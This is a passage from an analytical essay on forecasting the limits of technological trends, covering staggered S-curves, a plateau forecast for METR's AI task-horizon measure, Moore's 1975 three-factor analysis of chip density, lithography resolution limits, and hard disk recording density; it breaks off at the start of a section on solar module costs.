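Extending the earlier example of ten innovations, each of which doubles the metric, to twenty shows how little warning there is before such a trend ends. On a logarithmic scale, each S-curve takes about nine years to climb from 10% to 90% of its full height. The midpoints lie in years 1, 3, 5 and so on up to year 39, and no further innovations follow. The total number of doublings by year t is

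log₂ P(t) = σ((t − 1)/2) + σ((t − 3)/2) + … + σ((t − 39)/2),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the standard logistic curve. The straight line in the table below is an exact doubling every two years.

| Year | Metric | Current growth rate | Metric as a share of the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 41% a year | 100% |
| 20 | 1,024 | 41% a year | 100% |
| 30 | 32,600 | 41% a year | 100% |
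| 35 | 176,000 | 38% a year | 95% |
| 40 | 653,000 | 19% a year | 62% |
| 45 | 995,000 | 2.6% a year | 17% |
| 50 | 1,044,000 | 0.2% a year | 3% |

For three decades the total is practically indistinguishable from an exponential, and the individual curves are not visible in it. The curves can produce this growth even if they are all identical on a logarithmic scale. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes each curve in Kurzweil's "cascade of S-curves" as steeper than those before it, but equal multiplications look progressively steeper on a linear scale.

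By year 35 the last innovation has delivered about a tenth of its gain, and no others follow it. The metric is only 5% below the straight line, a gap smaller than the noise in most real data. Ten years later growth has almost stopped. Someone tracking the supply of new innovations instead of the metric would have noticed the problem several years earlier.

This result depends on innovations contributing nothing until their turn comes. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, prove a theorem about a product of staggered S-curves that behaves quite differently. Their product is

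f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα),

with k factors whose midpoints lie a distance α apart, where α is at least 2. Before time zero all k factors are growing exponentially at rate 1, so f grows like e^(kx). After that, the growth rate drops by about one each time a factor passes its midpoint. Adding up what the unfinished factors still lack gives approximately

ln f(x) ≈ −(α/2) × (k − x/α)²

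between time zero and the last midpoint. Beyond the last midpoint f lies between 1/4 and 1, so at most a fourfold gain remains.

Ge and colleagues describe the middle phase as exponential growth with a shrinking base. On a logarithmic chart it is a parabola that bends downwards almost from the start. Halfway through the phase, the growth rate has fallen by half and three-quarters of the logarithmic gain has already happened. All the factors in this model are growing from the beginning, so no new ones arrive later. Whether a product of staggered S-curves should produce a straight trend or one that is already bending therefore depends on whether the later factors are already contributing to growth or have yet to start.

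Chip density falls between the two patterns. Burg and Ausubel fitted it with two exponential phases, in which it doubled every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months afterwards.

### An early plateau forecast

Ge and colleagues applied their idea to METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) had reported a smooth trend, with the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Ge and colleagues treated the horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic ability of language models and the other for training them to reason step by step. Using data on 15 models, they put the midpoint of the first curve in November 2024 and that of the second in June 2026, with a plateau to follow unless a new breakthrough arrived. A single S-curve fitted to the same data had its midpoint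 in June 2025.

Since the midpoint is half the limit, the single curve implied a ceiling of twice the level of June 2025. GPT-5, released that August, could finish tasks that take about three hours, so the implied ceiling was roughly six hours or less. METR then estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The interval around this estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*), so the estimate alone did not rule out the ceiling. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* later reported roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, also with a warning about noise.

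The two-factor forecast held up longer because it departed from METR's exponential only after July 2026, but later evidence goes against it too. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate comes from a different index, made up of tasks that are easy to check, and may overstate the improvement. But even 1.3 times would be an acceleration, whereas the two-factor model predicted a plateau.

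The fit was already weak evidence for a plateau. Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their squared errors in raw task length, which gives a model that manages three hours far more weight than one that manages 30 seconds. METR had fitted the logarithm of task length, which gives equal percentage errors equal weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair. On their measure, the single S-curve also fitted much better than the product of two, so there was no particular reason in the data to split the trend into these factors. The reasoning curve was also based on barely a year of data, too little to locate its limit with any confidence.

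Ge and colleagues did not present their model as a firm forecast, and their claim that exponential growth ends if breakthroughs stop still holds. They leave it to people who know the field to judge how likely another breakthrough is. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI in developing new models, though it considers that number very uncertain too. In the formula g = r × ln m, this would mean more improvements a year, larger ones, or both. A curve fitted to past models contains no information about either change.

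## Moore's division of chip progress into three factors, 1959 to 1995

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Gordon Moore split the growth in components per chip since 1959 into three factors. He judged that the largest was nearly exhausted while the other two would continue, and forecast that Moore's law would slow down. He based this forecast on how much further each factor could improve, rather than on a curve fitted to the total. The case comes closer than the failed density limits of 1961 and 1972 to showing what happens when a factor actually runs out.

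Moore's count starts from a single component, the flat transistor that Fairchild introduced in 1959. It ends with a memory chip that Intel, the company he had since co-founded, brought out in 1975. Moore took the total gain to be the 65,000-fold rise implied by yearly doubling, and divided it up as follows (the yearly gains and log shares are calculated from his totals):

| Factor | Gain, 1959–1975 | Gain per year | Log share |
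|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area | 20-fold | 21% | 27% |
| Finer dimensions | 32-fold | 24% | 31% |
| "Circuit and device cleverness" | 100-fold | 33% | 42% |
| All three together | 64,000-fold | 100% | 100% |

### What each factor measured

A larger chip has room for more components but is also more likely to contain a defect that ruins it. If such defects fall at random, with an average of D per unit of area, a chip of area A has none with probability e^(−DA). Making chips 20 times larger without losing a larger share of them therefore requires cutting D by a factor of 20. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) says one of the main reasons for the fall in defect density was that manufacturers stopped printing with the mask in contact with the wafer and began projecting its image instead.

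Halving the width of the lines on a chip and the gaps between them cuts the area of a component to a quarter, because the component shrinks in both length and width. The first integrated circuits, in 1961, had lines about 25 micrometres wide, and the 1975 chip had lines 5 micrometres wide.

Cleverness mostly meant wasting less space. On early chips, wiring and the structures that electrically isolated neighbouring components took up much of the surface. Engineers found more compact ways to isolate components, and MOS transistors could sit closer together than the older kind. Designers also shrank components closer to the smallest size the factory could print. Mollick (2006) also credits computer-aided design.

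Moore measured only the first two factors. He calculated the third, which he called cleverness, by dividing the total gain by 640, the product of the first two.

### From the factors to a forecast

Moore expected chip area to keep growing at its old rate because nothing fundamental caused the harmful defects, so manufacturers could go on reducing them for as long as it was profitable. There was also plenty of room to shrink dimensions. Engineers had already made single transistors smaller than a micrometre, which suggested that finer lines could contribute at least as much again to chip progress as they had in the previous fifteen years.

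Moore based his view of cleverness on the last chip on his chart, a charge-coupled device (CCD). A CCD memory stores bits as packets of electric charge and passes them along a row of electrodes. Because the bits come out in sequence, the cells inside the array need no contacts of their own, and the electrodes can sit as close together as the factory can print them. That left almost no wasted area to remove. Moore estimated that cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four, and only for memories that deliver their data in sequence.

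The two remaining factors had together given a 640-fold gain, or 9.3 doublings in 16 years. On their own they would double the number of components every 1.7 years. Moore's published forecast was a doubling every two years because he rounded their share of the progress down. He explained in 1995 that area and dimensions seemed to account for "more like 60 percent" of the progress, but he thought the data too rough for that figure and settled on half. Their share of the logarithmic gain was 58%. Halving the growth rate lengthened the doubling time from one year to two. Over twenty years, rounding 58% down to 50% reduces the projected gain from 3,200-fold to 1,000-fold.

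Moore's 60% is a log share, and a 60% share of a yearly doubling is growth of 52% a year. Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) misreads it as a growth rate. It correctly calculates that area and dimensions together added 50% a year, but then revises this to 60% a year because of Moore's remark and arrives at a doubling time of 18 months.

### The memories that never arrived

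Moore projected that the yearly doubling would continue for another five years before slowing. "I knew too much," he wrote of this decision in *Moore's Law at 40* (Moore, 2006). Intel had a 64-kilobit CCD memory almost ready and was working on a 256-kilobit one, and these would have kept the industry on the old trend for a while.

Others in the industry were at least as confident. In *Device Design for CCD Digital Memory*, Amelio, of Fairchild's research laboratory, expected CCD memories to cost about a quarter as much per bit as the alternatives and eventually to outsell every other kind of semiconductor memory by number of bits. According to the Computer History Museum's *1977*, many companies launched CCD memories with great fanfare, but the products failed in the market.

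The problem was radiation from chip packages, which contain traces of radioactive material. The alpha particles from this material release enough charge in the silicon to erase stored bits, and CCDs are especially sensitive to this. (The same sensitivity makes them good at detecting light, and they were later used in cameras for many years.) Intel released no more CCD memories after its first, and growth slowed immediately.

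In 1995 Moore wrote that his calculation had implied an immediate slowdown, but that he had overruled it because of what he knew about coming products. This gives the calculation slightly too much credit. The 1975 paper had estimated that cleverness could contribute another factor of four, which at the old pace of 33% a year would have lasted 4.8 years, almost exactly the delay Moore drew. The three factors imply an immediate slowdown only if no further gains from cleverness were possible. Moore's product knowledge and his published estimate of the remaining gains therefore led to the same mistake, while the simpler version of the calculation, which left out cleverness, turned out well.

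### Twenty years of results

Counting the bits on the largest memory chips is a way to compare the forecasts without having to decide what counts as a component. Intel's 1975 chip held 16 kilobits. The next size up, a 64-kilobit DRAM (the ordinary type of computer memory), reached the market in 1979. In 1995 Moore expected the 64-megabit DRAM to go on sale that year or the next.

| From 1975 onwards | Gain by 1979 | Gain by 1995 |
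|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 16-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
| Moore's forecast: five more years of yearly doubling, then every two years | 16-fold | 5,800-fold |
| Area and dimensions alone, at their old rates | 5-fold | 3,200-fold |
| Doubling every two years from the start | 4-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Bits on actual memory chips | 4-fold | 4,100-fold |

In 1979 Moore's published forecast was four times too high, while a forecast from the two size factors alone was within about a quarter of the actual figure. By 1995 Moore's forecast was only 40% too high, and the size-factor forecast was 22% too low. Moore's forecast had included five extra years of yearly doubling, which made it too high, but its rounded growth rate after that was too low, and the two errors largely cancelled. Extending the old trend to 1995 would have given a figure wrong by a factor of more than 250.

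Moore also checked the factors separately in his 1995 review. Line widths had stayed almost exactly on the exponential trend of the first fifteen years, which he called spectacular. Chip area had grown slightly more slowly than before, though the difference was within the error of the data. He was much less sure about extrapolating either trend, because equipment costs were rising and he had doubts about optics.

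Losing most of the largest factor therefore slowed the trend but did not end it, and neither of the other factors sped up at the time to compensate. One of them, finer lines, did speed up later. In the 2006 essay, Moore describes how chipmakers noticed that a new generation of manufacturing arrived every three years, and moved to every two to get ahead of their competitors. Each generation doubled density, so the contribution of finer lines grew 1.5 times as fast. No one could have predicted this change from the 1975 measurements.

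### Whether cleverness had run out

Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, objects to the arithmetic behind the third factor. Moore plotted the 1975 chip at about 32,000 components, two for each bit, but then calculated as if it had about 65,000. Using the lower number reduces the residual from 100 to 50 and its log share from 42% to 38%, which is still the largest of the three. Because the residual halves when the total is corrected, it is a poor measure of anything engineers did.

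The forecast does not depend on it. Moore measured area and dimensions directly, so their combined doubling time stays at 1.7 years whatever the total was. Tuomi also questions the 32-fold gain from finer lines, since lines five times finer should give only a 25-fold gain. But that shrinkage took place between 1961 and 1975, and Moore's figure comes from a straight line drawn through all sixteen years. At the same pace, a 25-fold gain over those fourteen years becomes 40-fold over sixteen. Using 25 instead of 32 raises the combined doubling time only to 1.8 years, and using 40 lowers it to just under 1.7.

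A more serious problem is that cleverness probably had not run out. Moore based his judgement on the CCD, the most tightly packed kind of memory, but CCD memories then disappeared. Amelio had expected CCDs to fit three or four times as many bits into the same area as DRAMs, which replaced them at the front of the trend, so DRAM designers still had wasted space to remove.

They seem to have removed a good deal of it. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Applying three-dimensional cell structures to DRAM*, each new generation came after three years and had four times as many bits, on a chip 1.4 times larger, with memory cells almost a third the area of the previous ones. At the rate Moore gives for the period in *No Exponential is Forever*, finer lines alone would have shrunk the cells only to half their area. Better cells must have supplied the remaining gain of about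 1.5-fold per generation. That is 14% a year, well below the 33% of the years before 1975, but still more than a quarter of the growth in bits per chip on a logarithmic scale.

The split is rough because these are round numbers from different sources. But Mollick's data on 43 DRAM chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s also suggest that finer lines explain only part of the progress. The chips' density doubled about every 26 months, or every 31 months if one compounds the 31% yearly rate he also gives. Finer lines alone would have doubled it only every three years.

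Some of the gain came from building memory cells vertically, which Moore's reasoning about flat layouts left out. A DRAM cell stores its bit as charge on a capacitor, which cannot hold enough charge if it is too small. In 1975, the year of Moore's forecast, Hideo Sunami of Hitachi invented a cell with the capacitor in a trench cut into the silicon. A year later his colleague Mitsumasa Koyanagi invented one with the capacitor stacked on top of the transistor. Manufacturers began selling chips with such cells in the second half of the 1980s, when flat capacitors could shrink no further. Even an insider who knew Intel's next products well could miss an invention that would matter ten years later.

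If cleverness kept contributing, a forecast from the two size factors alone should have fallen further short of the real trend than it did. The likely reason is that growth in chip area slowed more than Moore thought, from 21% a year before 1975 to 12% a year (1.4-fold every three years). The simple forecast came close partly because its overestimate of chip area offset its omission of cleverness.

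It would help to measure design directly instead of treating it as a remainder, and this is possible for DRAM. SemiWiki gives the area of a memory cell as A × F², where F is the size of the smallest printed feature and A depends only on the cell's architecture. A forecaster who tracks A can see whether designers are still finding ways to save space, without counting errors in the other factors as changes in design.

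### How far one case goes

The result also depends on tracking memory chips. Tuomi estimates that transistor counts on Intel's microprocessors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, and closer to every 33 months after the 80386 of the mid-1980s. Those counts grew more slowly than the size factors, even though the same industry was making the chips with similar equipment. Processors are harder to design than memory chips, and extra space on a chip adds transistors only if designers know how to use it.

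Moore also chose which chips to plot. His 1975 chart has no points between 1965 and 1968, and Mollick cites Moore's later explanation that few products in those years came close to the complexity that factories could achieve. Omitting the less complex products is reasonable in a chart of the technology's limit, but it makes the history of the total look steadier than the history of actual products, and this difference carries over into the residual.

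Moore published his forecast before the outcome was known, which gives it a great advantage over most stories about technological trends. But people remember it because it worked, and Moore calculated the most accurate version, the 1.7-year one, but decided not to use it. There is no comparable record of forecasters who divided a trend into factors, judged one exhausted and were wrong.

In his 1975 paper, Moore remarked that wafers had been growing about as fast as the chips on them and could be expected to continue doing so. A colleague at Intel later extrapolated that trend to 2000 and told him that wafers would then be 57 inches across. When Moore told the story, the largest wafers in use were 300 millimetres across, or about 12 inches.

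## Component limits that were predicted and passed: lithography and disk drives

Finer lines were one of the three factors in Moore's calculation. How fine the lines can be depends on several factors in the machine that prints them. From 1977 onwards, chipmakers repeatedly passed limits for this machine that specialists had calculated were close. The arithmetic was usually correct, but some of the numbers described only the equipment of the time.

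A limit calculated this way may be a physical ceiling, which holds for a stated class of device however engineers combine the factors, or it may hold only while the other factors keep their present values. The result looks the same in both cases, so a forecaster has to check what fixes each input.

### How experts arrived at 1.44 micrometres

A lithography machine projects an image of the mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating, the resist. The Rayleigh formula gives the size of the smallest feature that it can print:

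R = k₁ × λ / NA.

R is the resolution (smaller is better), λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. Fine patterns scatter light at wide angles, so a lens that collects only a narrow cone loses the fine detail. k₁ covers everything else that affects resolution, including the resist and how skillfully the factory runs the process.

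Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, reconstructed the early forecasts from trade journals and interviews with more than a hundred people in the industry. In 1977 experts took k₁ to be about 1.0 and the largest practical aperture to be about 0.167. The machines of the time used light of 436 nanometres, which gives a resolution of 2.6 micrometres. Experts doubted that wavelengths much below 240 nanometres would ever be practical, so they put the limit of the technology at 1.44 micrometres. (Henderson calls the 240-nanometre light the "i-line", a name that normally refers to 365 nanometres. With 365 the limit would have been 2.2 micrometres.)

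The obvious way out was a larger lens, but experts rejected it because of the depth of focus, the distance over which the image stays sharp:

D = k₂ × λ / NA²,

with k₂ equal to 0.5. No wafer is perfectly flat, and no machine holds it in exactly the right place, so chipmakers need some depth. Doubling the aperture halves the size of the features but leaves only a quarter of the depth. Chipmakers wanted a depth at least three times the resolution. The ratio D/R equals k₂/(k₁ × NA), and with k₁ at 1.0 it reaches 3 when the aperture is 0.167. The wavelength cancels out of the ratio, which is why a shorter wavelength seemed to be the only safe way forward.

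Combining the two formulas shows how much this conclusion assumed. If chipmakers insist on a ratio c between depth and resolution, the smallest feature they can print is

R = (c / k₂) × k₁² × λ.

With c at 3, k₂ at 0.5, k₁ at 1.0 and λ at 240 nanometres, the formula gives the experts' limit of 1,440 nanometres. The experts considered how far λ could fall but treated the other values as fixed. However, customers' requirements set c, and k₁ depended on the resists and working methods of the 1970s. Halving k₁ alone would have cut the limit to a quarter.

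### Lenses, resists and customers

All of these assumptions failed during the 1980s. The aperture of 0.167 suited the machines then in use, which scanned the image across the wafer with mirrors that were very hard to make with a larger aperture. Machines with glass lenses went on sale in 1978. Nikon and Canon, which already knew a great deal about optics, entered the business soon afterwards and greatly improved the lenses. By the end of the 1980s, apertures had reached about 0.43.

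The larger lenses were useful only because chipmakers had learned to work with less depth of focus. According to Henderson, leading factories came to accept a depth about equal to the resolution, for which the formula allows apertures up to 0.5. Meanwhile, better resists and tighter process control lowered k₁ to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories.

Improvements in optical lithography also made it harder for its expected replacements to compete. X-rays and electron beams have much shorter wavelengths than light, and IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. The first X-ray machines were designed to print features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by 1994 they would have needed to reach about 0.1 micrometres to be worth buying. They also needed masks as small as the finished pattern, whereas optical masks could be five times larger. According to *Limits of Lithography*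 (2001), a Bell Labs paper, it had always been cheaper to improve the optical machines slightly than to replace them.

Henderson points out that if X-ray lithography had arrived on schedule, the forecast would have seemed physically sound. Historians would have written that the older technology reached the limit set by its wavelengths, as the Rayleigh formula predicts, and nobody would have asked why apertures had stayed at 0.167.

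Henderson also concludes, much more broadly, that any forecast of a technology's limits from its internal logic is likely to be fundamentally misleading. Evidence from one industry, studied because its predicted limits had failed, cannot support such a general claim. Optical lithography also passed the experts' latest limit as of 1994, about 0.2 micrometres, but some of the limits it met later have held.

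### From 2.6 micrometres to 40 nanometres

In 1995 Moore saw no way for conventional optics to print features smaller than 0.18 micrometres. He admitted that people had said the same about one micrometre, but he thought that materials were the obstacle this time, because almost everything absorbs light at the wavelengths that would be needed. He was largely right about wavelength, since chipmakers moved to 193 nanometres and then abandoned their planned move to 157. But they eventually used 193-nanometre light to print lines more than four times finer than 0.18 micrometres.

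Part of the gain came from filling the gap between the lens and the wafer with water. A lens in air cannot have a numerical aperture above 1.0, however well it is made. Water raises that limit to about 1.44 because it bends light more strongly than air. *ASML Introduces the Industry's Highest NA Immersion Tool for Volume Chip Production* (2005) announced an increase from 0.93 to 1.2 and called 1.0 a "perceived" barrier, although it is a real one for lenses in air.

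By 2008 ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for these machines, had reached an aperture of 1.35. Laser Focus World's *Production optical lithography equipment accomplishes the seemingly impossible* (2008) gives the resolution of that design as 40 nanometres, which implies a k₁ of 0.28. The whole gain since the late 1970s then divides as follows:

| Factor | Late 1970s | 2008 | Gain | Log share |
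|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 436 nm | 193 nm | 2.3-fold | 20% |
| Numerical aperture | 0.167 | 1.35 | 8.1-fold | 50% |
| k₁ | 1.0 | 0.28 | 3.6-fold | 30% |
| Resolution | 2,600 nm | 40 nm | 65-fold | 100% |

Changes in wavelength, which the forecasters had thought decisive, accounted for only a fifth of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Their limit of 1.44 micrometres was 36 times too high, which means that about 1,300 times as many features can fit on a given area as they had predicted.

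The third factor, k₁, needs some caution because it is a remainder, like Moore's "cleverness". ASML's *Pushing k1 further* describes it as everything else that improves resolution, including control of the angles at which light strikes the mask and optical proximity correction, in which engineers distort the mask pattern so that it prints in the right shape. These are separate inventions, but they all lower k₁ and approach the same lower limit.

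The lower limit of k₁ can be calculated, and ASML gives it as 0.25. A pattern of parallel lines that repeats at a distance p splits the light into several beams, and the sines of neighbouring beams' angles differ by λ/p. The lens must capture at least two beams to form an image of the lines. Their sines can differ by at most 2 × NA, when the beams enter at opposite edges of the lens, so p cannot be smaller than λ/(2 × NA). Each line takes up half of p, so its width cannot be less than 0.25 × λ/NA.

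With 193-nanometre light and an aperture of 1.35, the resolution limit is 36 nanometres. The machine that ASML announced in 2008 could print at 38 nanometres. ASML had almost no room left to lower k₁ and very little to raise the aperture, and its page for a later model, *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i*, still lists an aperture of 1.35. A forecaster who calculated this limit in 2008 would have been right about it.

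But the limit applies to a single exposure. Chipmakers can print one set of lines and then a second set in the gaps, which makes the finished pattern finer than one exposure could print. Flagello, in *Forecasting Optical Lithography*, wrote in 2016 that factories were mass-producing features about 10 nanometres wide, one-twentieth of the wavelength, though the spacing between features had shrunk less. Each extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the one before, so cost came to limit resolution. Flagello, who worked for Nikon, called forecasting in this field "a fool's errand".

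### Extreme ultraviolet light: same technology or successor?

The next wavelength, 13.5 nanometres, or extreme ultraviolet (EUV), reached mass production in the late 2010s. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Product details on Environmental Expert list a tin-plasma light source, a numerical aperture of 0.33 and a resolution of 13 nanometres.

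The wavelength had fallen 14-fold, but the resolution was only about three times finer than the 38 nanometres of the best immersion machine, because the aperture had dropped to a quarter of its former value and k₁ had risen from 0.27 to 0.32. The change of wavelength therefore undid much of the gain from decades of work on the other factors, although it also gave engineers new room to improve them.

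Chipmakers have started using ASML's "High NA" EUV machines, which raise the aperture to 0.55. According to The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*, they print features about 40% smaller, or roughly 8 nanometres. They cost about $400 million each, twice as much as ordinary EUV machines. In July 2026 ASML announced that Intel was using them in volume production for selected layers of some processors (*High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*, 2026). TrendForce (2026) reports that ten were running at four customers by September. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to start production with them in 2028, and TSMC in 2030.

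The larger aperture also means that a High NA machine, with masks of the present size, exposes only half the usual area at once. ASML (2026) and Intel tell customers either to fit the design into the smaller field or to stitch two exposures together, and they are working on a mask twice as large. Until that mask is available, chipmakers partly trade chip area, which was another of Moore's factors, for finer lines.

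People disagree about whether EUV counts as optical lithography. Intel describes 193-nanometre immersion, EUV and High NA as one evolution. The machines still project a mask onto resist, and the Rayleigh formula still holds. Flagello counted EUV among the rivals of optical lithography that had failed to arrive on time, since forecasters had promised it for the 45-nanometre node. Flagello had a reason to see it that way, because Nikon doesn't sell EUV machines, but EUV's light source, optics and masks are new, and its 13.5-nanometre wavelength is much closer to X-rays than to visible light.

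Whether EUV counts as the same technology or a successor changes what the history seems to show. If it is the same technology, wavelength has supplied about 60% of the logarithmic gain between the late 1970s and High NA, and aperture and k₁ about 20% each. If it is a successor, then optical lithography did reach a limit, and a method with a much shorter wavelength took over the finest layers, decades later than experts expected in 1977. Someone deciding which machines to develop has to settle this question, but someone forecasting transistor density does not, because lithography affects density only through the width and spacing of the printed lines.

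EUV also has a limit: a single exposure at 13.5 nanometres cannot print lines finer than 3.4 nanometres, because an aperture in a vacuum cannot exceed 1.0 and k₁ cannot fall below 0.25. Lines could therefore become at most 2.4 times finer than 8 nanometres, which would increase density less than sixfold. Wccftech's *The Future Of EUV* reports that ASML is already planning apertures beyond 0.55, but no real machine will reach 1.0.

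### Disk drives and the plateaus that firms disagreed about

Hard disk drives offer a longer and less encouraging record of component limits. A drive stores bits as magnetised patches on spinning platters, and a head floating just above the surface reads and writes them. Recording density is the product of bits per inch along a track and tracks per inch across the platter. Computer History Museum's *2014* puts IBM's first drive, from 1956, at 100 bits per inch and 20 tracks per inch, or 2,000 bits per square inch. An IBM drive of 1971 had 4,040 bits per inch and 192 tracks per inch, or about 780,000 bits per square inch. Between the two drives, track density rose about tenfold and bit density along the track about fortyfold.

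Clayton Christensen found in *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992) that recording density across the disk drive industry rose 34% a year from 1970 to 1989, about 260-fold, while manufacturers adopted and abandoned one component technology after another. Individual components followed S-curves, but firms' estimates of where the same component would plateau differed by almost a factor of ten. At 34% a year, a tenfold difference in density is nearly eight years of progress, so one manufacturer could give up on a component that a competitor went on improving for years.

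Christensen suspected that firms partly caused the plateaus themselves. As Henderson summarises the argument, a firm that expects a component to reach its limit moves its engineers to a replacement, and the old component then stops improving. A flattening curve is therefore poor evidence of a physical limit unless someone was still trying hard to improve the component.

Some component limits were real but did not stop the trend. *Strategies for Survival in Fast-Changing Industries* (Christensen, Suarez and Utterback, 1996) describes one such limit, in the motors that move a disk drive's head from track to track. Cheap drives used stepper motors, which turn in fixed steps and could not correct the head's position if the next track was not exactly one step away. Disks expand and contract with temperature, so the tracks had to be far enough apart to allow for this. Stepper motors allowed about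 450 tracks per inch in 1983. Manufacturers then got around the limit by going back to an older type, the voice coil motor, which moves continuously and can correct its position as the drive runs. By 1994, drives with these motors had reached 4,500 tracks per inch.

### A magnetic limit that slowed the trend

In *The future of magnetic data storage technology* (2000), Thompson and Best of IBM called earlier attempts to predict the limits of magnetic recording "dismal failures". Those attempts had put the maximum at 2, 7 and 130 megabits per square inch, but by 2000 the best drives stored about 10,000 megabits per square inch. Thompson and Best still made their own forecast, based on how heat affects very small magnets.

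Each bit covered a few hundred magnetic grains. Because the grains lie at random, using fewer per bit makes the signal noisier, so engineers had shrunk the grains along with everything else. Halving every dimension quadruples the density but leaves each grain with an eighth of its volume, and so an eighth of the magnetic energy that keeps it pointing the right way. Below a diameter of about 10 nanometres, heat at room temperature can flip a grain, erasing the data. If engineers kept shrinking everything in proportion, this would happen at around 40 gigabits per square inch, only four times the density at the time.

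Thompson and Best then considered what else could change. Engineers could use a material whose magnetisation is harder to flip, make the bits less elongated so that larger grains would work, and correct more errors in software. Together these measures might reach 100 to 200 gigabits. Perpendicular recording, which magnetises the grains at right angles to the surface, might multiply that by two to four, for a maximum of 800 gigabits. They expected serious difficulties within five years, after which growth would slow but not stop.

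The level was too low again. Perpendicular recording reached 1,000 gigabits per square inch in 2014. But growth did slow, and by more than the passing of yet another limit would suggest. The rates up to 2005 in the table below come from the Computer History Museum and from Thompson and Best. The next one uses the 100 gigabits that Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* reported in 2005, and the last is an estimate from the capacity of a platter:

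| Period | Growth in density per year |
|---|---|
| 1956–1971 | 50% |
| 1971–1991 | 25% |
| 1991–2005 | 60% |
| 2005–2014 | 29% |
| 2015–2026 | 12% |

The museum's figure of 25% is well below Christensen's 34% for nearly the same years, so the rates depend on which drives one counts. That uncertainty is small compared with the drop from 60% to 12%.

In 2015, Greenspun (2019), the author of *Has disk drive progress stalled?*, bought a 6-terabyte drive with five platters. By 2026, Seagate's largest drives held 44 terabytes on ten platters, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Жорсткі диски HAMR місткістю 50 ТБ від Seagate з'являться у 2027 році*. Capacity per platter had risen from 1.2 to 4.4 terabytes in eleven years. Tom's Hardware reports that density stayed near 1.1 terabits per square inch for several of those years, while the capacity of the largest drives doubled from 10 terabytes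 in 2016 to 20 in 2021. Extra platters were a second factor that helped keep capacity growing for a while, but a drive of standard height can hold only a limited number.

People who extended the trend did worse than the pessimists. In 2002, after capacity had doubled annually for five years, the science writer Brian Hayes calculated that the same growth would yield a 120-terabyte drive by 2012. In *Where's My Petabyte Disk Drive?* (2016), he found that density had fallen three orders of magnitude short of the extrapolation. Hayes thought the surge, not the slowdown, needed explaining. He attributed it to more sensitive heads and then perpendicular recording arriving close together, with nothing comparable afterward. Thompson and Best had also credited the surge partly to fiercer competition and to IBM's decision to compete on technology.

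Hayes then used a longer baseline, the half century over which density had grown tenfold every seven years on average. Starting from the 10-terabyte drives of 2016, that rate gives about 270 terabytes in 2026, six times too high. The industry's own roadmap was also too optimistic. AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014) reported a forecast that density would grow 30% a year and that new recording methods would lead to 100-terabyte drives in 2025.

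Such hopes rested mainly on heat-assisted recording. A smaller grain can keep its magnetic direction if its material is harder to magnetise, but then the head cannot write to it. A heat-assisted drive briefly warms the spot with a tiny laser so that the head can flip the grains, which hold their new direction once they cool. This removes a constraint that Thompson and Best had treated as fixed by the materials of the write head. Heat-assisted drives took far longer to reach the market than the roadmap assumed. According to *50-терабайтные жесткие диски Seagate выйдут уже в 2028 году* (2026), they made up about 40% of Seagate's shipments of high-capacity drives for data centres by July 2026, and Seagate planned to ship 50-terabyte drives in volume in 2028.

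Heat-assisted recording has restarted the growth in density, but not at its old rate. Seagate's roadmap goes from 44-terabyte drives in 2026 to drives of more than 80 terabytes in 2031 or 2032, which is growth of about 10 to 13% a year.

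## How many factors carry a trend: solar panels and AI chips

Disk density grew fastest when two improvements arrived close together, and it slowed when nothing comparable followed. A trend that depends on so few improvements is easy to interrupt. Many of Keller's "thousands of innovations" improve the same factor and so face the same limit, which makes the trend they support easier to interrupt than one might expect from their number. A forecaster therefore needs to know how many different factors they improve.

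Log shares offer a way to count factors without treating a tiny one as the equal of a large one. If the shares are s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, the effective number of factors is

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²).

Five equal factors have an effective number of five. If one of the five supplies 90% of the growth and the other four supply 2.5% each, the effective number is 1.2. Gabaix's formula for firms contains the same sum of squares, so a trend with an effective number of five should be about as smooth as one with five equal, independent factors. Moore's three factors have an effective number of 2.9, the three factors of lithographic resolution up to 2008 have one of 2.6, and Keller's two factors of core speed have one of 1.7.

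### What made solar panels cheaper

The most careful count of this kind concerns solar modules, the finished panels that leave the factory. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, collected data for 1980, 2001 and 2012 and wrote the cost of a module as a formula. With the constants left out, the cost per watt is proportional to

(1 / ηy) × [ρvp + c + (p₀/A) × (K/K₀)^(−b)].

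Here η is the efficiency, or the share of the sunlight's energy that the module turns into electricity, and y is the yield, the share of products that come out of the factory without faults. The three terms in the square brackets are costs per unit of area:

- Silicon costs ρvp, where ρ is its density, v the thickness used (including waste) and p its price.
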